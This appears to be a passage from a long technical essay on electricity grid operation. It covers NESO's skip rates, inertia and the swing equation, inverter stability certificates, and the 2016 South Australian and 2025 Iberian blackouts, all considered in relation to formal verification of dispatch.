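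Suppose engineers need 4 MWh more in one five-minute period. A battery offers 1 MWh at £95 per MWh, gas plant B offers 3 MWh at £110, and gas plant C offers 2 MWh at £130. A fourth unit is cheaper still but needs an hour to start, so Stage 5 removes it. The battery and plant B are in merit. If engineers instead take 3 MWh from B and 1 MWh from C, they skip the battery's 1 MWh. The Post-System Action rate is 25 per cent (1 of 4 MWh), and the extra cost is £35. If they also accepted 6 MWh for system reasons in the same period, the All-Balancing Mechanism rate is 10 per cent (1 of 10 MWh).

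But the engineers may have been right to skip the battery. Suppose it holds only 1 MWh, and half an hour later the cheapest alternative costs £300. Using the battery immediately would cost £95 now and £300 later. Saving it would cost £130 now and £95 later, which is £170 less in total. The method still records a skip because it treats each five-minute period separately.

The skip rate is therefore a poor substitute for the optimality gap that scheduling software reports. It counts megawatt-hours, not money, and gives no lower bound on the cost of running the grid for a day. An industry respondent made a similar point when NESO consulted on *Skip Rates Behind Active Thermal Constraints* (2026), which describes a related method for areas where the lines are full. The respondent called the method a "complex heuristic" and thought the industry would have more confidence in a linear program. NESO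 accepted that the method had limitations but kept it for consistency with the existing measure. The method also assumes that every generator in an area is equally effective at relieving a constraint, which is false in general, as the three-node example in the section on power flow shows.

### The record since January 2025

| Month | Skip rate |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 43% |
| October 2025 | 36% |
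| December 2025 | 32% |
| April 2026 | 31% |
| May 2026 | 30% |
| June 2026 | 35% |
| July 2026 | 39% |

In February 2026, *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (Dyke, 2026) set a target for the average skip rate of 30 per cent from January to June. NESO narrowly missed it, averaging 31 per cent. The summer rise is partly seasonal, since the rate in July 2026 was still 2.4 percentage points lower than in July 2025. However, the year-on-year improvement had been larger in May, at 9 points, according to NESO's *May 2026 Monthly Reported Metrics Incentives Report* (2026).

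Battery owners have complained for years that engineers favour gas plants. The average skip rate for batteries fell from 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 38 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. By July it had risen to about 44 per cent, the same as a year earlier. Over that year, battery energy in merit had nearly tripled, from 138 to 374 GWh, and skipped energy had risen from 61 to 166 GWh. NESO suggests that engineers sometimes committed slower plants early and held batteries back for flexibility, then did not need them when conditions changed.

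Modo Energy, which sells market data, reports in *ME BESS GB* that NESO took only 5 per cent of in-merit battery offers in August 2026. Under NESO's definition, engineers took more than half of them in July, so Modo is almost certainly using a different definition.

### Why engineers skip cheaper units

NESO spent months looking for the causes and finished its main quantitative tests in April 2026. Its analysts examined 25 hypotheses using correlations, predictive models and causal models. They rated an effect strong if it changed the skip rate by more than 2 percentage points, affected more than 5 per cent of the relevant volume or had a correlation above 0.7. The thresholds for a moderate effect were 0.5 points, 1 per cent and 0.3. Where the tests disagreed, the analysts used some judgement. The table groups the main results from NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*.

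| Kind of cause | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of measurement | Units held ready for frequency response | Pumped storage kept spinning | Limits on how fast units change output; the method's 5% buffer on constraints |
| Reserve | Units under newer reserve contracts | | Units under an older reserve contract; actions to create spare capacity |
| Software and data links | | Open Balancing Platform; older dispatch-advice tool; failed connections to units | |
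| Forecasts | | Wind | Demand; flows on undersea cables |
| Engineers' decisions | Dearer units accepted in a different zone | Spare capacity kept for the peak; replacing wind that engineers had turned down | Individual discretion; difficult conditions; swings in frequency |

Two of the three strong effects involve units that were already doing another job. A battery that must stand ready to correct the frequency is not really available to supply energy, so an engineer who passes over it has not wasted anything. NESO has changed its method to account for frequency response and plans to do the same for reserve. These changes will lower the reported rate without saving any money.

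The third strong effect, between zones, may be a software problem. NESO lists it under engineers' decisions but intends to monitor it as new systems arrive. Differences between individual engineers explained little of the skipping. Total experience was only weakly related to skips, though the relationship was moderate for people who had worked fewer of the shifts in the data.

The study does not divide the skip rate into shares for software, data, constraints and caution. The causes overlap, and a model that combined them gave inconclusive results. As a rough estimate, software would account for 1.5 to 6 percentage points of a skip rate that averaged 31 per cent, if each of its three moderate ratings stood for a change of 0.5 to 2 points and the effects simply added up. This excludes the zonal effect. Caution before the evening peak had a clear effect only for some units. For constraints,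 NESO reports a complex causal relationship between skips and the flows across network boundaries before engineers act.

### Bulk dispatch and the missing battery data

NESO is building software called the Open Balancing Platform to replace its older dispatch tools, and expects to complete the replacement by 2027. The platform chooses instructions for batteries and small units and sends hundreds of instructions with one command. With the older tools, a large gas plant was attractive partly because one instruction to it could replace dozens to smaller units.

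NESO's predecessor launched the platform in December 2023, halted bulk dispatch soon afterwards and restarted it in January 2024. During the halt, engineers could return to their earlier methods. Dalrymple's gatekeeper has a similar fallback, but a failed check would trigger it before any instruction went out. By early 2025, the average daily volume from batteries was 425 per cent higher than in the last quarter of 2023, and the number of instructions to them was 1,347 per cent higher.

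Even a perfect optimizer would not have known how long a battery could sustain its output. A power station can usually run for as long as it has fuel, but a 100 MW battery may be able to supply 100 MW for two hours or for ten minutes. A change to the Grid Code, GC0166, requires owners to tell NESO how much energy a battery can still deliver and how much it can absorb. It also introduces a figure for the energy the battery will hold later. Ofgem approved the change in October 2025, and owners had until 5 November 2026 to supply the first two figures. Without them, a verifier could not prove that a schedule relying on batteries would last through the evening peak. The new data will help the existing software as much as any verified successor.

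If engineers stop a battery behind a full power line from exporting in one half-hour, its operator may try to export again in the next. Taking the cheapest action each half-hour can therefore cost the most over the whole day. Engineers who expect this may pass the battery over, which counts as a skip. NESO consulted until 26 November 2026 on remedies, such as turning down generators before batteries behind full lines.

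### The heatwave of June 2026

Skip rates concern money, but the same engineers must also keep the grid secure. On 23 June 2026, during a heatwave that reached a record 37.7°C, wholesale prices passed £500 per megawatt-hour (Young, 2026, *Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system*). That day NESO issued an emergency instruction on the undersea cable to the Netherlands and requested emergency assistance on a cable to France (Ofgem, 2026, *Post-event regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system*). Emergency assistance is help from a neighbouring grid operator when ordinary trades are not enough, and the neighbour can refuse it.

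In the evening, frequency stayed below 49.8 Hz for extended periods, according to EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026). It remained within the statutory limits, and NESO's *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* describes 49.8 Hz as an internal guideline for routine conditions. NESO then issued margin notices, which ask companies to make more capacity available, for the evenings of 24 and 26 June. The first was also NESO's first ever in summer.

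Two of the tools engineers rely on were weaker than usual. Since 20 May, grid operators in Europe had limited NESO's trades against the day-ahead schedule to 300 MW on each affected cable and 1,500 MW in total. NESO wrote in its May report, dated 23 June, that it had no concerns about the effect on security. Demand forecasts were also poor, with an average day-ahead error of 922 MW in June, compared with 546 MW over the previous five Junes. NESO had been rebuilding its forecasts with machine learning, but a move to new IT systems had delayed the work.

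The most serious claim is that power flows exceeded five transmission limits on 23 June, one by 700 MW, and that engineers had "no available pre or post-action mitigation options". It comes from Watt-Logic's *Is Ofgem failing in its statutory duties* (2026), a post on a blog critical of NESO, which relays a report in *The Times* about an internal NESO paper.

If that is right, no dispatch within the engineers' reach could have kept the grid within all its limits. A convex relaxation might have proved this on the day, or an AC optimizer might have found a dispatch that the engineers had missed. In the first case, a gatekeeper would have had nothing to approve, although doing nothing was not safe either. The specification would therefore need to rank the limits so that the software could choose which to break first and by how much. NESO already ranks its frequency limits this way, since it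 would break the 49.8 Hz guideline before the statutory limit of 49.5 Hz.

The inquiries have not settled whether the grid was secure. In a letter, NESO (2026) summarised the whistleblowers' allegations. One was that communications staff had urged engineers not to take certain stabilising actions, and that nobody had recorded this. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland interviewed 36 witnesses and reported on 19 October that it found no evidence of direct interference or of instructions to suppress records. Some witnesses said that senior managers lacked a clear understanding of control-room work. The firm's remit excluded the security of the grid. NESO's technical review is due on 11 December 2026, and Ofgem aims to publish its conclusions by the end of January 2027.

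Ofgem's *Regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* also requires NESO to establish whether the control room's records adequately show what engineers decided and why. A verifier would produce much of this record automatically by listing each proposed action and the limits it would have met or broken.

### Warnings in the autumn

NESO cut exports to Denmark and Norway in September because it expected a shortage, but Watts found that none followed. It issued a margin notice for the evening of 6 October, calling it a "precautionary measure" (Wise, *Electricity grid operator asks market for more back-up power generation*, 2026). It used emergency assistance again in the week before 14 October (NESO, *Emergency Assistance*, 2026). The cap on cable trades, due to last until the end of the year, may have made emergency assistance more likely by leaving NESO fewer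 ordinary ways to change the flows. Between 24 and 27 November, NESO issued ten margin notices, counting revisions, and cancelled them all.

Engineers can raise many false alarms without being too cautious. If NESO issued a notice whenever it saw a one-in-ten chance of a shortage, about nine in ten notices would be false alarms even if its judgement were perfect. Companies also respond to a notice by offering more capacity, which can prevent the shortage it warned of. If each notice came with a probability, outsiders could test NESO's judgement by checking whether shortages threatened about as often as it had predicted.

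The November notices also show that the problem lay in the network. Each gave the size of the expected gap and the amount of generation that NESO could not count because of network constraints. Watts (2026), in *Britain's zombie exports cost £36m in four days*, points out that the second figure was larger every time. On 26 November, NESO wanted 2.79 GW of extra margin while almost 6 GW could not be delivered because the lines were full. It was paying Scottish wind farms to switch off and paying traders on the continent to give up power they had just bought.

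### What better dispatch could save

Balancing cost £1,167 million from April to July 2026. At that rate, a full year would cost £3.5 billion, although costs vary with the season. Constraints, including those for voltage and inertia, accounted for 73 per cent of the total. The other 27 per cent, about £310 million, went on purposes such as reserve, frequency response and correcting the energy balance.

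The headline skip rate covers only energy actions, so eliminating skips would affect only part of the smaller share. Engineers skipped 241 GWh in July. If each skipped megawatt-hour cost an extra £10, the skips cost £2.4 million, less than 1 per cent of that month's balancing bill. Eliminating skips would save £200 million a year, the low end of Ammann's "hundreds of millions", only if they wasted an average of £69 per megawatt-hour, even if every month were as bad as July and every skip avoidable. That is 40 per cent of the average offer price, an implausible gap between two units available at the same time.

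Ordinary improvements have also already achieved some of the possible gains. Better data, better tools and changes in control-room practice cut the skip rate by 11 percentage points, or about a quarter, between January and December 2025. Dyke considers the easy gains "largely behind us". Most of the remaining causes that NESO has identified call for better software or data, or a different way of counting, none of which requires a formal proof. Proofs could still make it easier to trust software that sends hundreds of instructions at once.

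Constraints offer more room for savings. At July's average prices, NESO paid about £157 for each megawatt-hour of production it moved from one side of a full line to the other. Saving £200 million a year would take 1.27 million MWh of extra flow across full boundaries, or 145 MW in every hour of the year. That is a small percentage of the capacity of a boundary that can carry several thousand megawatts. The saving per megawatt-hour would be larger where NESO pays wind farms to turn down.

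The sixth premise is therefore much stronger for network limits than for the choice of units. A verifier would create this value if it could prove that a boundary can safely carry more power than engineers now allow, including after the double-circuit fault that NESO must plan for. Voltage or stability, rather than line heating, sets the limit at many boundaries, so the proof would have to cover how the grid behaves in the seconds after a fault.

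## Frequency stability in a grid with few spinning generators

The power flow equations cannot show whether a grid will survive the first seconds after a fault. For a grid of large spinning generators, one short equation predicts the fall in frequency well. But software controls how wind farms, solar farms and batteries respond, and in 2016 a software setting unknown to the system operator contributed to a blackout across all of South Australia.

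### The swing equation

A rotor with moment of inertia J, turning at angular speed ω, stores kinetic energy ½Jω². Its energy changes at a rate Pm − Pe, where Pm is the mechanical power that the turbine supplies and Pe is the electrical power that the grid draws. Since all the machines turn in step, their combined energy is proportional to the square of the frequency f. If E is the combined energy at the nominal frequency f₀, then near f₀

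(2E / f₀) × df/dt = Pm − Pe

with Pm and Pe now summed over all the machines. Engineers call this the swing equation. Immediately after a sudden loss of power ΔP, before any control has responded, the frequency falls at a rate of

f₀ ΔP / 2E

If a 50 Hz grid loses 1,800 MW of generation with 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s) of stored energy, the lowest level Ofgem has approved for Great Britain, frequency falls at 50 × 1.8 / (2 × 102), or about 0.44 Hz per second. With 200 GVA·s, it falls at about 0.23 Hz per second. If nothing responded, frequency would reach 49.2 Hz, the lowest level allowed after the loss of one large unit, in 1.8 seconds in the first case and 3.6 in the second. When a spinning generator fails, the grid also loses its stored energy, so the calculation should count only the energy in the machines that remain.

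Primary response is the automatic increase in output that stops the fall. Frequency reaches its lowest point, the nadir, when the response equals the lost power. Suppose the response starts after d seconds and then rises steadily, taking T seconds to replace the whole loss. The average shortfall during the rise is half the loss, so the total fall is

(f₀ ΔP / 2E) × (d + T/2)

Low inertia is safe if batteries or generators respond fast enough. With 102 GVA·s of inertia, batteries that start after half a second and reach full power a second later would limit the fall in frequency to 0.44 Hz. Generators that start at once but take six seconds to reach full power would let frequency fall by 1.3 Hz, far enough for relays to cut off consumers. With 200 GVA·s, the same generators would keep frequency above 49.3 Hz.

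This calculation would serve as a certificate for the frequency limit, and a checker could confirm it in microseconds. It is slightly conservative because it ignores the small drop in demand as consumers' motors slow down. But it also assumes that every provider delivers its full response and that frequency is the same across the whole grid.

### Grid-following and grid-forming inverters

An inverter produces alternating current by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second. Most are grid-following, meaning they measure the voltage wave at their terminals, track its timing with a control loop called a phase-locked loop, and inject a current in step with it. Other equipment has to produce the wave they follow.

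A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage wave, as a spinning generator does. When the grid's frequency drops, the inverter's wave gets ahead of the grid's, which pushes more power out within milliseconds. Designers can program the inverter to imitate a chosen amount of inertia, but its transistors can carry only a little more than their rated current. By the swing equation, a battery imitating 1 GVA·s must add about 18 MW when frequency falls at 0.44 Hz per second, and 40 MW when it falls at 1 Hz per second. A battery with only 30 MW to spare could supply that inertia in the first case but not the second.

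In the first moments after a fault, a spinning generator's response depends mostly on its mass and construction, while an inverter's depends on its code and settings. Wind turbines in South Australia, for example, suspend their normal controls and enter a "ride-through" mode when voltage drops below a threshold. The threshold varies between turbines from 80 to 90 per cent of normal voltage, so a dip to 85 per cent would change the behaviour of some turbines but not others.

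### Phasor and transient models

Engineers simulate such events with two kinds of model. Phasor (RMS) models represent each voltage and current by its magnitude and phase angle, and assume that the network adjusts instantly to any change. Electromagnetic-transient (EMT) models track the full waveforms and the energy stored in lines and transformers. EMT models need time steps on the order of microseconds, according to *Methodologies for offshore wind power plants stability analysis* (2024), while phasor models can use much longer ones. Simulating 20 seconds takes 4,000 steps of 5 milliseconds, or 2 million steps of 10 microseconds. *Comparative Assessment of Frequency Scans using EMT and RMS Models* (2026) argues that the spread of inverters makes EMT simulation necessary, but that the computation required keeps many system operators on phasor models.

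A phasor model can wrongly indicate that a grid is stable. In *Limitations of RMS-based Stability Assessment of Converter-based Grids*, Jane-Soneira, Stanojev and colleagues (2026) modelled a small industrial grid with one wind turbine, three transformers and a connection to the main network. They used commercial software to calculate the phasor model's four eigenvalues, which show whether small disturbances die away or grow, and all four indicated stability. But an EMT simulation of the same grid, with the industrial load switched off, showed a growing oscillation at about 3,400 Hz. The turbine's controls were interacting with electrical behaviour of the network that the phasor model left out.

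Eigenvalues are hard to apply directly to an EMT model because its voltages never stop oscillating, so it has no fixed point. Jane-Soneira and colleagues described the network in a frame of reference that rotates with the voltage, in which a steady wave becomes a constant, and then used eigenvalues to find the instability. A proof of stability using this model would cover the fast oscillation without the need to simulate every wave.

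To build such a model, a verifier needs the inverter's equations. Manufacturers often treat their control code as a trade secret and supply a compiled EMT model, which an operator can run but not read. Running it tests one disturbance at a time, but a proof has to cover every disturbance in a range. Models from different manufacturers may also need different time steps or software.

Generic phasor models have published equations, but they simplify the converter, its protection and the plant's controller. Even a close match with the manufacturer's model can be misleading. *Control-Layer Interpretation of Reactive Power Recovery Limits in EMT-RMS Model Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which one model's reactive-power value describes what the converter can physically deliver, while a similar value in the other model is an operating limit set by the plant's controller. The two models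 could agree in every test and then diverge when someone changed the operating limit.

### The South Australian blackout of 2016

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia. The Australian Energy Market Operator's final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), records six voltage dips within about 90 seconds. The state was using 1,826 MW, of which wind farms supplied 883 MW, gas generators 330 MW and imports from Victoria 613 MW. The gas generators stored only about 3,000 megawatt-seconds of energy.

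The turbines rode through the first voltage dips as intended. But eight wind farms had a protection setting that cut their output after too many dips in a short period. Five reached their limit at the third dip they counted, and three at the sixth. A ninth farm dropped to zero output during deep dips and recovered slowly. The nine farms lost 456 MW of output in less than seven seconds.

Power from Victoria made up the difference, raising the flow on the Heywood interconnector, the main link between the states, to about 890 MW. The maximum scheduled flow was 600 MW. The voltage waves in the two states moved more than 90 degrees apart. Beyond 90 degrees, the link carries less power as the angle widens. A relay disconnected the link to prevent damage, as it was designed to do.

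South Australia was then 966 MW short. The swing equation gives an initial fall in frequency of about 8 Hz per second, and AEMO reported about 6. The equation leaves out energy stored in consumers' motors, and frequency is also hard to measure when voltages change so abruptly. At 6 Hz per second, frequency takes a third of a second to fall from 49 Hz, where relays started to cut off demand, to 47 Hz, below which generators were allowed to disconnect. Each relay and its circuit breaker needed 0.15 to 0.25 seconds to act. They did not stop the fall in time, and all 850,000 customers lost power. In AEMO's simulations, cutting off demand this way worked reliably when frequency fell at up to 3 Hz per second and almost never above 4.

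The link had failed after similar losses of generation three times before.

| Date | Generation lost in South Australia | Stored energy (MW·s) | Did relays cut off enough demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 1999 | 520 MW | 10,693 | Yes |
| 8 March 2004 | 480 MW | 7,617 | Yes |
| 14 March 2005 | 465 MW | 11,127 | Yes |
| 28 September 2016 | 456 MW | 3,000 | No |

AEMO identified low inertia as the main difference. But more inertia might not have kept the grid running in 2016. Even if the relays had worked perfectly, about 800 MW of demand would have remained, possibly more than the generators still running could supply.

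### A setting missing from the models

AEMO had not known that the turbines counted dips. None of the models it had received from the affected wind farms included the feature, and its checks on new plants focused on severe single faults. The setting was meant to protect the turbines, since each dip strains a turbine's moving parts and heats the resistors that absorb its surplus energy. The energy company AGL replied that its wind farms had performed as designed and met their performance standards.

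Without the setting, the grid would probably have survived. In AEMO's simulations, it stayed connected to Victoria after losing the three lines and a fourth that failed later, even with another 200 MW of wind power lost to high wind speeds. AEMO also concluded that preparing that day for the simultaneous loss of six vulnerable lines would not have prevented the blackout. A stricter specification would not have helped, because the gap was in the world model, as with Hornsea and Little Barford in 2019.

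A correct model would also have to track how many voltage dips each wind farm has counted. Two farms with the same output and voltage can respond differently to the next dip if one has already counted two and the other none. Electrical measurements at that moment do not show the count, so a verifier would have to get it from the turbines or assume the worst case.

The owners fixed the problem largely by changing settings. Some turbines went from tolerating two dips in two minutes to tolerating six, and others to at least 15. In March 2017, three severe faults hit the grid within two seconds, and every running turbine in the group that had tolerated only two dips stayed connected. AEMO also limited imports so that losing the link alone would not make frequency fall faster than 3 Hz per second. By the swing equation, that would allow at most 360 MW of imports when stored energy is 3,000 megawatt-seconds.

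More detailed simulation reduces some errors but doesn't eliminate them. At the Waterloo wind farm, the real turbines entered ride-through mode during the faults, but the phasor model never did because it averaged the voltages of the three phases. AEMO's EMT model represented the phases separately and reproduced the response to one fault, but it missed another because its simulated voltage stayed a fraction of a per cent above the threshold. Modelling every turbine separately would have been more accurate but practically impossible for a whole state. A verifier can handle a near miss by checking both outcomes, but if ten wind farms are near their thresholds, it has 1,024 combinations to check.

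### Buying inertia in 2025 and 2026

Operators can also buy inertia from synchronous condensers or grid-forming batteries to replace some of what is lost when power stations close. A synchronous condenser is a spinning machine, like a generator without a turbine, that draws a little power to keep turning and supplies inertia and reactive power. NESO's *Great Britain’s First Grid Forming Battery Connects in Scotland* (2025) reports that NESO awarded ten contracts worth £323 million, five for each technology, which together provide 6.75 GVA·s of inertia for Great Britain, and that the first two projects began operating in March 2025. EconoTimes' *Statkraft’s First Grid-Forming Battery Enters Commercial Operation in Scotland* reports that Statkraft's battery at Neilston in Scotland entered commercial operation in November 2026.

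NESO also buys inertia from existing plants for a year at a time. It expected to pay £25.4 million for 5 GVA·s from October 2025 to September 2026, or about £5.1 million per GVA·s. This is close to the most NESO expects to save by lowering the national minimum, which is £5.3 million a year per GVA·s.

In the next annual round, synchronous condensers and gas turbines won all 7.3 GVA·s and batteries won nothing, although some of the rejected batteries were already operating, according to Electrical Review's *NESO awards no battery storage contracts in Stability Market Round 2*. NESO replied that it had not excluded any technology and had applied its published criteria. Batteries did better in the contracts announced in December 2026, which cover two grid-forming batteries and six synchronous condensers (Pattanaik, 2026, *NESO announces new battery and stability deals targeting $11bn saving*).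 In Australia, the network company Transgrid has opened a route for 900 MW of grid-forming batteries in New South Wales, where the cost of condensers has risen by 38 per cent (Heynes, 2026, *Australia’s Transgrid opens pathway for 900MW of grid-forming battery storage*).

A synchronous condenser's inertia is easier to verify than a battery's because it follows from the machine's mass and speed. A battery's inertia depends on its software, spare current and state of charge, all of which the operator has to know at the moment of the fault.

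### What a stability certificate can cover

Researchers are developing stability certificates based on a local condition for each device. If every device meets its condition, a theorem guarantees that the whole grid is stable, without requiring one enormous model of all the inverters.

One stability condition limits gain, the size of a device's response to a disturbance. If a disturbance always comes back smaller after passing through the device and the network, it dies away. Another condition limits phase, the shift in timing between the disturbance and the response, so that the response cannot reinforce the disturbance. Earlier criteria combined the two, but required every inverter to meet the same kind of condition at any given frequency. This worked poorly for mixed grids, because grid-following inverters tend to have low gain while grid-forming ones have favourable phase. In *Partitioned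 Mixed Small Gain–Phase Decentralized Stability Criterion for Power Systems*, Cifelli and Anta (2026) proved a criterion that lets each group meet a different condition. It outperformed the standard criteria on a two-inverter system and a 39-node test grid.

*Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids* (2026) instead uses passivity. A passive device cannot give out more energy than it has taken in and stored, so it cannot feed an oscillation. The method can also compensate for devices that are not passive.

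Local conditions could make secret code less of a problem, because an engineer can measure an inverter's gain and phase without reading its program, by applying small disturbances at many frequencies. *Comparative Assessment of Frequency Scans using EMT and RMS Models* uses such scans to compare a spinning generator with three inverter designs. But a scan covers only the frequencies and operating conditions tested, so a proof would still need the manufacturer's guarantee about the untested ones.

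These criteria are sufficient conditions, so a grid that fails them may still be stable. Cifelli and Anta's criterion also uses linear responses, which describe an inverter only during small disturbances, so it would not cover an inverter that reaches its current limit or a turbine that disconnects after its third voltage dip. The South Australian wind farms could have passed such a test on the morning of the blackout.

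The first premise, that the physics is known and computable, is therefore only partly true of a grid with many inverters. Engineers know how wires and rotors behave, but an inverter's manufacturer chooses how it responds to a fault and can change that response with a software update. EMT models can compute the response, but only for a limited number of cases on a large grid. To prove more, a verifier would need binding statements from manufacturers about how their equipment behaves at its current limit, near its voltage thresholds and after repeated voltage dips.

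## Voltage control and the 2025 Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power because voltages rose too high, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. A minute before the first large plant disconnected, voltages on Spain's main network were below 420 kV, and N-1 calculations had shown all morning that the grid was secure. As in South Australia, the operator's calculations did not include some of the settings inside power plants that mattered.

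### Why reactive power has to be local

When a line with reactance X and voltage V delivers reactive power Q, the voltage at its far end drops by roughly XQ/V. Real power mostly changes the voltage's phase angle. A 400 kV line about 250 km long has a typical reactance of 80 ohms. Delivering 100 MW of real power over this line lowers the voltage at the far end by 0.5 kV. Delivering 100 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) lowers it by 21 kV, to just under the usual minimum of 380 kV. If the far end sends 100 Mvar back, its voltage rises by 19 kV. Operators therefore need equipment near each town or wind farm to supply or absorb reactive power.

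A power line supplies reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current, so a heavily loaded line is a net absorber and a lightly loaded one is a net supplier. Operators correct the balance with the equipment below. The response times come mainly from *The Iberian Blackout* (Alalem Albustami and Taha, 2025).

| Equipment | Reactive power | Response to a voltage change |
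|---|---|---|
| Generator with a voltage regulator | Supplies or absorbs | A few hundred milliseconds |
| Inverter in voltage-control mode | Supplies or absorbs | Tens to a few hundred milliseconds |
| STATCOM (a power-electronic compensator) | Supplies or absorbs | About 100 milliseconds |
| Shunt reactor (a large coil) | Absorbs | Half a minute or more if staff switch it by hand |
| Inverter at fixed power factor | A fixed proportion of its real power | None |

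### The limit on power transfer

Voltage also limits how much real power a line can deliver. Let E be the voltage at the near end, V the voltage at the far end and δ the angle between them. Without resistance, the power flow equations give the power that arrives:

P = EV sin δ / X

Q = (EV cos δ − V²) / X

A load at unity power factor draws no reactive power, so Q = 0 and V = E cos δ. Substituting this into the first equation gives

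P = (E² / X) sin δ cos δ = (E² / 2X) sin 2δ

The sine reaches its maximum of 1 when δ is 45 degrees. The line can therefore deliver at most E²/2X, and at that point V is only 71 per cent of E. For the 80-ohm line, the limit is 1,000 MW. Below the limit, two voltages satisfy the equations for each load:

V² = (E² / 2) (1 ± √(1 − (P/Pmax)²))

| Load | Higher voltage | Lower voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 386 kV | 104 kV |
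| 900 MW | 339 kV | 212 kV |
| 990 MW | 302 kV | 262 kV |
| 1,000 MW | 283 kV | 283 kV |

Engineers call the plot of voltage against load a nose curve. Grids operate on the upper branch, where the first 500 MW lowers the voltage by 14 kV and the last 10 MW before the 1,000 MW limit lowers it by 19 kV. Equipment that held the far end at 400 kV would double the limit to 2,000 MW, but would have to supply 268 Mvar there at a load of 1,000 MW.

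Voltage collapse happens when a grid is pushed past the tip of this curve. If one of two parallel lines fails, for example, the limit halves, and the remaining line may be unable to carry the load at any voltage. A verifier can guard against this by using the power flow equations alone to check how far the grid is from the tip.

Overvoltage spreads differently, through relays that disconnect plants to protect them from high voltage. It tends to start when lines are lightly loaded, and the power flow equations still have a solution. If a disconnected plant was absorbing reactive power, its loss raises the voltage at its neighbours, whose relays may then act too. Whether this becomes a cascade depends on the relay settings, which do not appear in the power flow equations.

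### From oscillations to blackout

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up an expert panel that published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the final report. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage oscillated 0.63 times a second. The panel traced this oscillation to unstable converter controls in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, the Iberian grid oscillated against the rest of the European grid about once every five seconds.

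Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting Spanish exports and reconnecting lines. With less power flowing over more lines, the lines absorbed less reactive power and supplied more, so voltages rose. Staff had also disconnected some reactors when voltages dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides.

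Wind and solar plants operating at fixed power factor provided most of the reactive power absorption in southern Spain. Citing the final report, Alalem Albustami and Taha write that these plants absorbed 2,300 Mvar, the connected reactors 1,300 Mvar and conventional power stations only 74 Mvar. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 20 Mvar for every 100 MW it produces. When large renewable plants reduced their output by 500 MW, the grid therefore lost about 100 Mvar of absorption while voltages were already rising.

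| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small wind and solar units by another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of wind and solar, which had been absorbing 165 Mvar |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in five provinces |
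| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

Over the same minute, the net demand of local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnected. This reduced the load on some transmission lines and raised voltages further.

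The Granada transformer disconnected while the 400 kV network beside it was at 417.9 kV, or 4.5 per cent above nominal. Its relay measured the voltage on the 220 kV side, which the transformer's fixed ratio put further above nominal, and acted without delay when that voltage reached 10 per cent above nominal.

As frequency fell, relays cut off consumers as designed, but removing demand tends to raise voltage. The panel's simulations showed that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade. Even much more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the European grid, according to a passage quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

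### Who was responsible

Spain's system operator, Red Eléctrica, mainly blamed generating companies. *The SO presents its report* (2025) attributes the blackout to one group of plants that disconnected incorrectly and another that broke the voltage-control rule, P.O. 7.4. This rule, from 2000, set how much reactive power conventional generators above 30 MW had to supply or absorb at each voltage, but not how fast they had to respond. Red Eléctrica checked their performance only afterwards, from 12 samples an hour, and counted the service as delivered if at least nine met the requirement. On the morning of the blackout, several generators met it in fewer than 75 per cent of samples, but the panel did not decide whether they had broken the rule.

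The generating companies regard voltage control on the transmission network as Red Eléctrica's job. Two of them, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. The review does not assign blame, but several of its findings concern the operator. Red Eléctrica had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling power stations than on any other day of 2025, and had not replaced one that became unavailable the night before. Its staff made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and switching that often can outpace the software that checks the effects.

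The Spanish government spread the blame more widely. Enlit, an energy news service, reports that the government's committee found too little voltage-control capacity, oscillations that made voltage hard to stabilise, and "apparently improper" disconnections of plants. The committee ruled out a cyberattack. Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible for energy, said that earlier action on voltage could have kept the grid from reaching the point of no return, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025).

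The panel also found many interacting causes and left it to the authorities to determine liability. Red Eléctrica still denies wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

These accounts disagree more about each party's duties than about the physics. Red Eléctrica could have scheduled more power stations, and the stations it did schedule could have absorbed more reactive power. In defending itself, Red Eléctrica admitted that its day-ahead calculations assumed every plant would comply with the rules, an assumption that matters for any safety proof.

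### What a verifier would have approved

Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on occasion, while most of Europe used a limit of 420 kV. The Granada transformer disconnected at a voltage below both limits. The panel's factual report puts the voltage at 435.4 kV when the first Badajoz plants disconnected, at 12:33:16.46, but notes that the loss of generation may already have affected the reading (Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*). If the reading is right, the network there exceeded Spain's upper limit about five seconds before the last lines to France opened. EPRI found that voltages had entered the emergency range in several places earlier that morning, so a specification based on the normal range would have triggered an alarm much sooner.

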